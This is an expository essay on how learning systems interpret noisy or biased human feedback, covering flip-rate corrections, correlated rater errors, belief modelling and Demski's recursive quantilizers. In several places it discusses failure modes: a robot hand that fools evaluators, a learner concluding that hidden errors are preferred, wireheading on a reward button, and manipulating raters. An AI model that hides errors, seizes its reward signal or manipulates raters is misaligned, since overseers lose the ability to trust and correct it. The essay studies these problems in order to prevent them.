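The correction multiplies the loss on every recorded choice, right or wrong, by (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), and the loss on the opposite choice by −e/(1 − 2e). It relies on the errors cancelling across the dataset and, unlike the mixture formula, doesn't cap the influence of a single wrong label. At a flip rate of 10%, the two weights are 1.125 and −0.125. At 40% they are 3 and −2, so chance patterns in the data have much more effect. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and improves with the square root of the number of comparisons. By that measure, a developer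 needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons with 10% of labels flipped as with clean data, and 25 times as many with 40% flipped. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Both corrections, in this simple form, assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. A flip rate of 30%, though correct on average, would be wrong for almost every individual label in the dataset where Wu reversed only the closest 30% of comparisons.

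### Trainers who praise near misses

A fixed error rate also does not account for how wrong an action is. In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) asked 40 people to train a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared on one of the four edges of a picture and moved to one of six points there. It moved at random, with some points more likely than others, so the dog could go to the best point and miss the rat, or go to a worse one and catch it. After each attempt, the trainer could give positive feedback, negative feedback or none.

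An earlier method assumed that trainers praise only the best action, apart from errors at a fixed rate, which the experiment set at 10%. He and colleagues instead assumed that praise becomes gradually less likely as an action moves away from the best one:

P(praise) = μ × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the action the trainer prefers, μ is the chance that she praises that action, and σ sets how quickly the chance of praise falls as d grows. The algorithm alternates between guessing the best action for each edge and adjusting σ to match the feedback so far.

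The choice of model changes how strong a single "good" is as evidence. Suppose μ is 0.9 and σ is one position. A trainer then praises the best point 90% of the time and its neighbour 55% of the time. Praise for a point is therefore only about 1.6 to 1 evidence that the point, rather than its neighbour, is the best one. The fixed-error method would count the same praise as 9 to 1 evidence.

He and colleagues report that their algorithm outperformed both the fixed-error method and one that counted praise as +1 and criticism as −1, in the dog experiment and in a second experiment on people's lighting preferences. It also performed well in simulations where trainers gave feedback differently from how the algorithm assumes, which matters because real trainers won't follow a neat curve. But the approach depends on knowing which actions are close to each other, which is much harder to determine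 for two essays than for six points on a line.

### Data that no error rate describes

Some corrupt feedback has no useful pattern. A group of raters might coordinate their answers, or a program might fill in the forms. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied an extreme version in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). They assumed that some fraction of the data is good and made no assumptions about the rest, which an adversary could have chosen.

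If the good data are a minority, no method can reliably pick them out. Suppose 30% of raters are careful, and the rest include two other groups of the same size, each consistent in its own way. A learner then has three coherent sets of opinions and no reason to prefer one. Charikar and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, a learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct. They also showed that a small set of verified data can be enough to extract the right answer from a much larger untrusted set.

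This is encouraging for AI developers, since carefully checking a few hundred labels takes much less work than checking a million. But someone still has to trust those few hundred as a gold standard, and Demski's problem is how to learn without one.

Another option is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer rather than a single score, which some reward models do by estimating several percentiles. To estimate the 10th percentile, developers penalise a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The prediction then settles at a level that 10% of the scores fall below.

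Suppose raters all give one answer 3 out of 5, while half of them rate another answer 5 and half rate it 1. Both answers average 3, but a model that predicts the distribution of ratings can distinguish them, and a developer could use it to train a chatbot to avoid answers that some people find terrible. Modeling this disagreement with a flip rate would treat it as error. The spread still doesn't show whether the raters are right. If they all miss the same mistake, the model will predict a narrow range of high scores.

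### Ten labels that share a mistake

Virtual evidence is most dangerous when a learner counts the same mistake several times. Suppose ten raters approve the archiving plan and the assistant treats each approval as separate evidence of 9 to 1. Multiplied together, the approvals are worth about 3.5 billion to 1. If the assistant was 20% confident in the plan beforehand, it ends up with odds of about 870 million to 1 in the plan's favor. It would then need seven independent pieces of contrary evidence, each worth 20 to 1, to doubt the plan.

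If the raters all saw the same misleading summary, the ten approvals may provide no more evidence than one. The assistant allowed for error in each label but still put almost all its probability on the wrong answer, because it treated the errors as independent.

Allowing for even a small chance of a shared mistake makes the ten approvals much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something about the summary would make all ten raters approve the plan whether or not it is good. Otherwise, each rater judges independently and is right 90% of the time. The chance of ten approvals is then about 36% if the plan is good and about 1% if it is bad, with nearly all of that 1% coming from the shared mistake. The approvals therefore favor the plan being good by about 36 to 1, instead of 3.5 billion to 1.

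Under the same assumptions, a hundred approvals out of a hundred would be almost worthless as evidence. Independent raters who are each wrong 10% of the time would almost never all agree, so perfect agreement mostly suggests that something misled them.

Correcting for random noise can make a shared bias worse. Suppose a confident tone leads 70% of raters to prefer the worse of two answers. An ordinary reward model would score the worse answer 0.85 higher. A developer who assumes that 10% of the labels are random flips would correct the 70% to 75%, which widens the gap to 1.10. The correction removes disagreement as if it were noise, but here some of the disagreement came from the raters who were right.

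### Is uncertainty enough?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed Demski's work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought Demski was asking for more than necessary. He argued that a way of interpreting feedback doesn't have to capture everything if it is good enough to lead to good outcomes, and that treating feedback as uncertain can often help by itself. He suspected that the Boltzmann model works for this reason, rather than because of the theories behind it. The model gives better actions a higher probability but never rules any action out.

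Demski replied in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, his December 2020 follow-up post. He agreed that the Boltzmann model works pretty well for current systems, but said it has to treat the most common choice as the one people value most, which is wrong wherever people make errors more often than correct choices. He pointed to psychologists' research on heuristics and biases, which covers mistakes people make predictably.

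In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If most raters preferred the answer "10 cents", the Boltzmann model would give it the higher score. The model can represent raters who are unsure or careless, but not raters who are usually wrong.

Shah accepted the point and said that developers should update the model as systems become more capable. He doubted that anyone would find a method that works at every level of capability, and preferred for developers to be able to notice a failure, fix it and continue. He also distinguished the training method from the system it produces, since developers might use the crude Boltzmann model to train a language model that interprets people's instructions much more sensibly than the Boltzmann model does.

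That could well happen when most of the feedback is right, since the language model then has plenty of good examples to learn from. But most of the feedback can be wrong even outside puzzles and without a superhuman system. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, people's verdicts were wrong more often than right after RLHF. A reward model fitted to such verdicts would tend to score wrong answers above right ones.

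Adding a flip rate doesn't solve this, because comparisons alone can't show whether the rate is above or below one half. Replacing e with 1 − e and s with 1 − s leaves P unchanged. If raters choose A 80% of the time, A may be better and the raters reliable, or A may be worse and the raters unreliable. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so more comparisons from the same raters can't decide between them.

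## Working out what the feedback meant

If more comparisons can't show whether raters are usually right, a learner has to find out some other way. It has to work this out together with people's values, because its estimate of how often the raters are right depends on its estimate of how good the answers they judged were.

Let F be the record of feedback, V what people want, and I the interpretation model, meaning the learner's assumptions about how what people say or choose relates to what they want. Bayes' rule then gives:

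P(V, I | F) ∝ P(F | V, I) × P(V) × P(I)

P(V) and P(I) measure how plausible the values and the interpretation are before any feedback arrives. P(F | V, I) is the probability that people who hold those values and express themselves in that way would have produced this record. The learner multiplies the three numbers for every combination of V and I, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

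In ordinary RLHF, developers choose one interpretation model, usually the Boltzmann model, and infer only V. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a more general formula that covers demonstrations as well as comparisons:

P(choice c | w, β) ∝ exp(β × r_w(ψ(c)))

Here ψ(c) is the behaviour that choice c represents, r_w is the value of that behaviour to a rater with values w, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. The weights w belong to V, while β and ψ belong to I. A learner that infers all three might conclude that a rater was careless, which lowers β, or that she interpreted the question differently, which changes ψ. Either conclusion also applies to her earlier choices.

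### The rater before lunch

Demski gives the example of a rater who judges badly before lunch. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being good. The rater normally labels 90% of answers correctly, but the learner assigns a 10% probability to the possibility that before lunch she says "bad" 90% of the time, regardless of the answer's quality.

At 11:45 she marks the answer "bad". If the answer is good, the chance of that label is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it is bad, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.90. The probability that the answer is good therefore falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.90), or about 0.17.

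The rater then marks three more answers "bad", although the learner already has information showing that all three are good. A normally reliable rater would make three such mistakes in a row 0.1% of the time, while a rater who says "bad" to nearly everything would do so 73% of the time.

| Evidence so far | Chance that her labels before lunch are worthless | Chance that the first answer is good |
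|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| She marks the first answer "bad" | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| She also marks one known good answer "bad" | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| She marks a second one "bad" | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| She marks a third one "bad" | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The first answer's probability returned to about 0.50 without anyone reviewing the answer again, because the learner revised its model of the rater and gave her old label almost no weight. If the learner had treated the label as virtual evidence with a fixed strength, the probability would still be very low.

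A learner that had stored only the result, 0.17, could not have done this. It also needs to store how its beliefs about the answer and the rater are connected. In this small example, four probabilities would be enough, one for each combination of a good or bad answer and a reliable or unreliable rater. But the raw feedback is worth storing too, because people keep thinking of new ways it could have gone wrong. If a developer discovers that the rating form had been cutting off the last paragraph of long answers, the learner needs the original labels, answers and form to work out which labels to doubt.

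The example is crude because it assumes that before lunch the rater says "bad" 90% of the time whatever she is rating, which makes her occasional "good" uninformative too. Real people who are hard to please often mean their praise, but a learner with only these two interpretation models could never learn this.

### Words and categories that shift

*Learning Normativity* asks for each piece of feedback to come with a "cloud of possible interpretations", and the same calculation works for words. Suppose a reviewer calls a draft "weird", and the learner thinks it equally likely that she uses the word to mean "unusual" or "bad". Later she calls two other drafts "weird" and publishes both. She might publish such a draft 5% of the time if "weird" meant "bad", and perhaps 50% of the time if it meant "unusual". Publishing both therefore makes "unusual" 100 times as likely as "bad", and the learner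 should stop treating her comment on the first draft as a criticism.

A system that misinterprets feedback can respond to the wrong problem. If someone says "I don't understand" about a plan they understand but dislike, an assistant that took the words literally would keep explaining the plan in simpler language.

Feedback is harder to reinterpret when the system changes its categories. If a system stops distinguishing fruits from vegetables, whether it can still use its old "fruit" and "vegetable" labels depends on how it stored them. A system that stored each label as the correct output of its vegetable detector loses the labels when it removes the detector. But if it stored them as things people said, it can still infer why someone would call a tomato a vegetable, probably because tomatoes go in salads and aren't sweet. The old labels then remain good evidence about how people eat tomatoes.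 Demski wants school grammar to remain useful in the same way, even if its categories turn out to be less sound than teachers claim.

He thinks the general solution is to learn a mapping from what people say to what they mean, with the lunch problem and the tomatoes as special cases. But he doesn't provide such a mapping. Other researchers have worked out particular interpretation models in more detail.

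### What the rater thought she saw

In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball, so the evaluators approved. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. If a learner knows that she thought the hand was grasping the ball, her approval is good evidence that she likes grasping.

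To make this precise, they describe everything an AI system does by a list of features, and assume that a person's judgement adds up the features she cares about:

true value = sum over features of (how much of the feature is there) × (how much she likes it)

her score = sum over features of (how much she believes is there) × (how much she likes it)

Her likes and dislikes are the same in both lines. A human belief model consists of the features, a rule for how strongly each is actually present, a rule for how strongly she believes each is present, and any limits on what she could plausibly like. Given that model and her scores, the learner solves the second line for her likes and dislikes, then substitutes them into the first.

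One of the paper's examples concerns a child, Alice, and four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together give 2 for a non-linear plot and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story if these are the only features that matter to her.

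In a later example, a person rates blocks of computer code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. If she doesn't recognise a vulnerability in any other block either, vulnerabilities never affect her scores, so the scores fit every possible opinion about vulnerabilities equally well. A learner could wrongly conclude that she likes vulnerabilities.

Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They find it by working out how the true values would change under every permitted change to her likes and dislikes that leaves all her scores the same. The ambiguity vanishes if the true feature list of each thing the system could do is a weighted sum of feature lists she believed in. When nothing limits what she could like, this condition is also necessary.

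In practice, this means the rater has to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time. Adding one block in which she does spot a vulnerability is enough to repair the example. Suppose she gives that block −4, and gives 1 to the block whose vulnerability she missed because she thinks it is simply valid code. Validity is then worth 1 and a vulnerability −5, so the learner can use the rater's own opinions to correct her rating of the block she approved from 1 to −4.

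Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone of what she believes about each piece of code, but Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different model if it covers the true one. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the true model allows. If the covering model also has no ambiguity, the learner will recover the right values. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers, so making it more flexible can bring ambiguity back. To address this, they propose using whatever else developers know. In a small grid world where a hand has to press a button, assuming that the rater doesn't care which way round the scene is removes an ambiguity that a more general model can't resolve.

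They suggest building such a model for real systems by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features, since there is evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in them. A second version of the AI model would stand in for the rater. Developers could prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable copy, hoping it shares the rater's blind spots. The developers would fit the rater's scores using the second version's features, then apply the result to the first version's features.

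The proposal is much simpler when the rater's only limitation is missing information. Developers train the reward model on exactly what the rater saw, then give it the full record when it scores new behaviour. For the hidden installation errors, they would train it on the logs alone.

Lang and Forré call their way of imitating the rater's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. An AI model that writes like a layperson may still represent the expert's answer internally. Lang and Forré's guarantee also weakens when people compare outputs, as they do in most RLHF, instead of scoring them. The paper is theoretical, and its examples illustrate the mathematics without testing it on real raters.

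### Feedback as a message

Raters also choose their words for a reason. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a game in which Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle and wants to tell Bob which. She can send one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

Taken literally, "red" could mean the triangle or the circle, and "not a pipe" could mean any of the objects. But Bob knows that Alice is trying to help. If she had the circle, she would have said "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. She had a better message for either red object, so "not a pipe" must mean the square. Bob starts from the literal reading, then updates on the fact that Alice chose the message that works best under that reading. In this game, repeating the update changes nothing.

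Feedback forms work similarly. If a form offers "inaccurate", "rude" and "other problem", a rater who ticks the last box has probably also told the developer that the answer was accurate and polite. Wentworth wants to extend this kind of inference to everything people give an AI system, including its own source code. The system would treat that code as evidence of what its programmers wanted, which might let it recover from some of their bugs. It would have to start with an accurate enough model of people, and he hopes that small errors in the model would then shrink as the system learned.

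He writes that in some sense this solves basically none of the core problems of alignment. People don't think through many layers of implication when they choose their words, so the system needs a realistic model of a person instead of the perfectly strategic Alice. In the comments on the post, a reader mentions research which found that literal interpretation can be more robust because it rules out less.

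The game shows why. Suppose Alice says any true thing that comes to mind. When she says "red", she has the circle 40% of the time, because "red" is one of three true messages for the circle and one of two for the triangle. The clever Bob is certain that she has the triangle, while the literal Bob is rightly unsure.

Demski liked the idea and admitted that his own algorithm had nothing like it, but he objected to starting there. He argued that if programmers build in one model of communication, the system can never get beyond it. He would rather first work out how a system could learn at every level, and then teach it about communication as part of its general education. Treating the source code as a message might in principle let a system revise even its model of messages, but Demski thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed. His strategy depends on the system being able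 to move past its first model of communication, and he said there was essentially no theory of how it would.

I think of the two as disagreeing mostly about order, since Demski too wants a system to end up reading feedback as communication.

### Approval now or approval of what comes next

Someone who approves of a step may like the step itself or what it leads to. Alice may eat vegetables because she enjoys them or because she wants to stay healthy. If she eats them for her health and her assistant assumes she enjoys them, the mistake may do no harm for years. But if her doctor then tells her to avoid leafy greens, the assistant could keep serving them.

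The usual way of learning from comparisons assumes the first reading. When people compare two short clips of a system at work, the learner scores each clip by the total reward earned during it. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, the two clips should tie. But people will prefer the clip in which the robot moves toward the treasure, and the learner can fit that preference only by assigning reward to the squares themselves along the way.

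Something like this seems to have happened in a 2017 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player needs a key and has to climb a ladder to reach it. People compared clips, and the researchers fitted a reward function to their choices and trained a system on it. The system climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. According to Van Roy, the raters had approved of the ladder as a way to the key, but the learner had recorded it as a goal.

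Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, offer a different interpretation model, in which a clip's score is:

reward during the clip + value the person expects from where the clip ends

The learner can estimate both parts from people's choices. It can then assign approval of the ladder to the second part, so the system has no reason to stay there once the key is within reach.

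Separating people's goals from their forecasts also helps when they are wrong about how the world works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, report that feedback reflects what people believe about their surroundings as well as what they want, and that standard methods can mistake a misconception for a preference. Suppose a rater approves of restarting a server because she thinks it will fix a fault, when it actually deletes the evidence of what caused the fault. A learner that has separated her goal from her forecast can keep the goal of fixing the fault and use a better forecast of what the restart will do.

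### Why behaviour can't settle it

All of these methods start with some knowledge of how people produce feedback. It would be better if a learner could work that out from the feedback too. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone is not enough to do this, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

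They model a person as a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her complete pattern of behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). To simplify the problem, they assume that the learner knows π perfectly, so it can already predict what she will do in every situation. It only has to find p and R.

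Without further assumptions, any reward function is consistent with the person's behavior. For any such function R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs her policy π. So whatever an agent does to serve her, it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount under some reward function consistent with everything she has done.

Results like this usually go away if the learner prefers simple hypotheses, and a planner that ignores its input may look like a trick that such a preference would exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They then write down three pairs that produce exactly the right behaviour:

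- She wants nothing, and her planner always outputs π.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational about it.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she is perfectly irrational about it.

These pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Starting from the simplest pair that fits, we can write a short program that runs its planner on its reward function to get π, and another short program that turns π into any of the three pairs above. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer to describe than the simplest pair, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to reject them.

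The true explanation also has a rival that takes only a few extra instructions to describe. The rival pairs −R, the reverse of everything the person wants, with −p, a planner that first reverses the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel, so −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R. A learner that prefers simple explanations therefore can't distinguish someone who sensibly pursues her goals from someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

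Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the three degenerate ones. In support, they point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational. The theorem also assumes a reasonable programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could make the true explanation the shortest to express. But the reversed pair causes trouble even if the conjecture is false.

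Feedback doesn't avoid this problem, because giving feedback is also behavior. If a rater writes "I was tired this morning, ignore those labels", a learner still has to decide whether she wants them ignored, since someone who wanted them kept but always asked for the opposite of what she wanted would write the same note.

The general formula for choices has the same problem as the flip rate, because reversing the signs of both β and the values leaves every probability unchanged. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* rules this out by requiring β to be at least 0. This assumes that people don't systematically choose what they like least, which is sensible but wasn't derived from the choices.

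The learner used the three known answers to work out how the rater labels in the morning. Without them, a long run of "bad" labels from her mornings could have three explanations: she is as accurate as ever and all the answers were bad, she says "bad" whatever she reads, or she reverses her labels in the morning and all the answers were good. Each explanation gives every "bad" label a probability of 90%, so a thousand more of these labels would not change how plausible the explanations are relative to each other.

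The known answers help distinguish the first two explanations because the learner's information about those answers didn't come from her. They can't rule out the third, since a rater who has things backwards would also call good answers "bad". The learner avoided the third explanation only because the example gave that explanation no probability from the start.

Three answers of unknown quality would have helped a little in the original example, raising the learner's estimate for the first answer from 0.17 to 0.32. This works only because the learner assumed that half of all answers are good at any time of day, which made a run of bad ratings suspicious. If the hardest questions tend to arrive in the morning, that assumption is wrong, and the learner will attribute the bad ratings to the rater instead of to the difficulty of the questions.

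The learner doesn't have to be certain about the known answers, which matters if no feedback is perfect. If it is 95% sure that each of the three is good, the first answer recovers to 0.49, and if it is 80% sure, to 0.46. That confidence might come from someone running the code or a second reviewer checking the facts. Even then, the learner has to assume that the rater would call code good if it passes its tests. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that people must share many of them, because we routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

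### When the interpretation model is slightly wrong

Any assumption that people build in will be a little wrong, and small errors can grow very quickly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a case where the learner only slightly confuses what people want with what they expect will lead to it.

In the example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. From there it can reach an instrumental goal, worth −1 for every step it spends there, and then a terminal goal worth a large amount M, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy is to pass through the instrumental goal as fast as possible.

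Suppose M is 20 and the agent waits 100 steps on average before it can leave the common state. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learner has seen people approve of reaching the instrumental goal, and so values it at 1 instead of −1. With that mistaken value, it calculates that a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. So the agent stays there forever and actually loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

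Marklund and colleagues measure the degree of confusion by how much weight the learned reward puts on expected future value as opposed to true reward. They prove that for any weight above zero, however small, an agent that maximises the learned reward will always end up with the worst possible result if M is large enough and the wait long enough. The theorem is about an example they designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often real systems would fail this badly. It does refute the idea that rewarding people's intermediate goals will at worst make a system do things the way a person would.

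Errors about what a rater believes can be just as damaging. In the CUDA example, the rater who suspected a hidden failure with 20% probability gave the short log −2. A learner that knows this probability, and knows that stopping after the drivers is worth 0, can divide −2 by 0.2 and correctly conclude that a hidden failure is worth −10. If it thinks the probability was 40%, it gets −5, the same value as a visible failure, and concludes that hiding errors does no extra harm. At 50% it gets −4 and concludes that the user would rather have a failure hidden than see it.

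Small errors also add up when the same mistake affects many labels. The rater described earlier says "bad" 90% of the time before lunch, whatever she reads, so her labels from those hours are worthless. If the learner thinks she says "bad" to 90% of bad answers and 80% of good ones, it will treat one "bad" from her as evidence of only 9 to 8. But if a hundred of these labels all bear on one question, such as whether users want a chatbot to make jokes, and ninety of them are "bad", the learner will end up at about 39 to 1 against the jokes, even though the labels contained no information.

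A cautious designer might let the learner consider a wide range of interpretation models, so that the right one is probably among them. This helps protect against settling confidently on the wrong values, which may happen with a narrow range. But each added model may also add another set of values that fits the same feedback, so the learner may be unable to settle on any. Lang and Forré's result about covering models makes this drawback precise for their setting. To do better, the learner needs more information about how people give feedback, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the people who gave the feedback.

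## Learning how to interpret feedback, at every level

Suppose the rater who judges badly before lunch leaves the learner a note saying that she is too harsh in the late morning and that it should discount those labels. Her note is feedback too, and it may be wrong. Perhaps her late-morning labels are accurate and she just feels guilty about them. Someone has to write a rule for how far the learner should believe people about their own judgement.

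In *Learning Normativity*, Demski describes how this problem recurs at each level of learning. Since nobody can write down everything people want, developers have the system learn it from people. They then have to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there can lead it to manipulate people or to wirehead (take control of its own reward signal). They could have it learn how to learn as well, perhaps from examples in which people explain what somebody else was trying to do, but it would still need a rule for learning from those examples.

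Demski thinks each step helps, because people can give useful feedback about learning even when they can't write down their values. Each step also leaves a new rule to specify. For the rater's labels, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the feedback is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An answer | "This answer is bad." |
| 2 | How to read labels on answers | "Discount my labels from before lunch." |
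| 3 | How to judge advice about reading labels | "Don't believe raters who say they were tired unless their mistakes bear it out." |
| 4 | How to run checks like that one | "Don't check her against her colleagues, because they have the same habits." |

### One learner for all the levels

The levels have no natural end, so nobody could build and train a separate learner for each. Demski proposes a single learner that accepts feedback about any level and applies what it learns at one level to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for instance, is useful at almost every level. So is the lesson that a person's approval means little if the system manipulated her into giving it. Feedback could change any rule that such a learner uses.

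Jérémy found this unsatisfying, though he added that a research agenda doesn't need to have the answers. A preference for simplicity may help everywhere, but something still has to correct the learner when it applies that preference badly. The plan also assumes that the useful lessons run out as the levels rise. And a learner that criticises itself depends heavily on where it starts, so two learners could reach different conclusions from the same feedback. Jérémy also noted that Demski had argued that his criteria were useful without showing that safety depends on them. Demski later said he was more interested in whether meeting the criteria would be enough for safety than in whether it was necessary.

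### Feedback on how a system reaches its answers

Some faults don't show up in a system's answers. An assistant might give sound advice but choose it by predicting what will earn a thumbs-up. Process-level feedback lets a rater object to that method even when she finds no fault with the advice.

Demski argues that feedback on answers alone can't eliminate wireheading or manipulation. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button, and on 20 of 1,000 occasions she presses it by mistake or forgets to. If the robot can observe the button, the hypothesis "reward comes from the button" predicts all 1,000 outcomes, while "reward comes from helping" gets 20 wrong. Even if the helping hypothesis allows for a 2% error rate, the evidence favours the button hypothesis by more than 10^42 to 1. The button hypothesis correctly describes where rewards come from, so more rewards will only confirm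 it. The trainer needs a way to tell the robot that the button isn't the goal.

In principle, a Bayesian learner can easily accept that kind of feedback by deleting any hypothesis the trainer identifies as bad. But deleting one hypothesis makes the others more likely, including its close relatives. Suppose the learner has ten equally likely hypotheses, and five of them are variations on "get the button pressed". If the trainer finds one of the five and deletes it, the other nine share its probability, so the four remaining button hypotheses rise from 40% to 44% in total. She would have to find and delete each of those herself. Demski wants the learner to generalise from her criticism to the whole family.

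To generalise like that, the learner has to judge hypotheses, and its way of judging them may also be faulty. Demski therefore asks for feedback on the whole process, because if developers put one part of the system in charge of taking criticism for the rest, nobody could criticise that part.

### The November 2020 algorithm

*Learning Normativity* ends with an algorithm, which Demski offers as a proof of concept because he feared that his criteria would look impossible. He builds it out of quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of options, instead of taking the single highest score. It needs three inputs:

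- a value function, which scores options
- a trusted distribution, which generates options that are very unlikely to be catastrophic, though many may be mediocre
- a fraction q, which sets how strongly it selects

To write an email, a quantilizer might generate thousands of drafts like those a human assistant would write, score them, and pick one at random from the best 1%. A system that searched all possible text for the highest score might find something that scores well only because the value function is wrong about it.

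Any of the three inputs may be wrong, so in Demski's algorithm quantilizers select those too. Each option is a package that contains an answer for the user, a value function, a trusted distribution and a fraction. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a distribution over packages and draw three at random.
2. Take the value function from one, the trusted distribution from another and the fraction from the last.
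3. Use that trusted distribution to generate new packages, score them with the value function, and pick one at random from the top fraction.
4. Do this many times. The packages picked in this way form a new distribution, and the process starts again from there.
5. Stop when another round no longer changes the distribution. Draw a package and give the user its answer.

Mathematicians call a distribution like the one in the last step stationary. A well-shuffled deck has the same property, since shuffling it again leaves it just as well shuffled. Once the algorithm reaches a stationary distribution, another level of learning to learn would make no difference, which is how Demski collapses infinitely many levels into one.

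The process can reach a stationary distribution that isn't good. For example, if every package approves only of packages like itself, the process will settle down whatever those packages value. The final distribution depends on the starting one, so the learner assigns each possible starting distribution a probability of being the best one. When someone criticises a package, the learner lowers this probability for the starting distributions that tend to produce that package.

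People can give feedback by labelling answers, giving evidence about a value function, supplying records of human behaviour to show what a trusted distribution should look like, or marking code as suspicious. They can also comment on how a value function should judge other value functions. The learner converts all of this feedback into beliefs about starting distributions.

The conversion is also where the algorithm fails. Suppose the learner considers two candidate starting distributions equally likely. One leads to curt answers 40% of the time and the other 10% of the time. A user marks a curt answer as bad. One simple update would multiply each candidate's probability by the share of its answers that aren't curt, 60% and 90%. After normalization, the candidates' probabilities are 40% and 60%. Later the system learns that this user marks everything as bad before lunch. The probabilities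 stay the same because the learner translated the label only once, when it arrived. In Demski's words, the update is "fixed forever". The packages may get better at interpreting other data, but the algorithm never changes how it handles direct feedback. Demski considered this the most significant problem with the design.

He also found a flaw in the process-level feedback. The starting distribution might contain packages with harmful aims, which could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear from later rounds. By the time people inspect the result, the harmful packages are gone, and criticising that kind of code has no effect. People could delete harmful packages from the starting distribution directly, but they would be back to doing it one at a time.

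The algorithm would also be too slow to be practical. Producing each package takes three others, so one package after ten rounds requires 3^10, or 59,049, starting packages. To learn from one comment, the system has to build many such trees for each starting distribution it considers.

### The December 2020 algorithm

About three weeks later, *Recursive Quantilizers II* presented a new design that adds two demands to the idea of reinterpretable feedback. Robust listening means the system can never reach a state where it ignores people altogether, so they can always correct it when it goes wrong. Arbitrary reinterpretation means the system can completely change its reading of any feedback as it comes to understand people better. The two demands conflict, because a system that can reinterpret any feedback could take "stop" to mean "carry on".

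The packages are now question-answering systems. Each can answer users' ordinary questions, as well as questions about how to score systems like itself and which distribution of those systems is safe to choose from. The design borrows its structure from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal to train a model on the answers of a person assisted by earlier versions of the model.

1. People supply a trusted distribution of question-answering systems and a scoring rule. The rule reads explicit labels literally and may ignore written comments and context.
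2. A quantilizer uses both to select the first generation of systems, and a faster model learns to produce systems like them.
3. The quantilizer draws two systems from the first generation. It asks one for a scoring rule and the other for a trusted distribution, and uses these to select the second generation.
4. The process continues until a new generation is no different from the last.

No system grades itself, because the scoring rule always comes from a separately drawn system that may notice different mistakes.

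Demski reconciles robust listening with arbitrary reinterpretation by using them at different stages. Suppose people see a system do something stupid and label it as bad. At the first stage the label counts literally, so the selection rules out systems that behave that way. People can also give bad labels to systems that fail to penalise such behaviour when scoring others. Later generations of systems read the same labels with more understanding, and may conclude, for example, that labels people gave just before lunch deserve little weight. The final system therefore results from a careful reading of the labels, but still depends entirely on the earlier literal reading.

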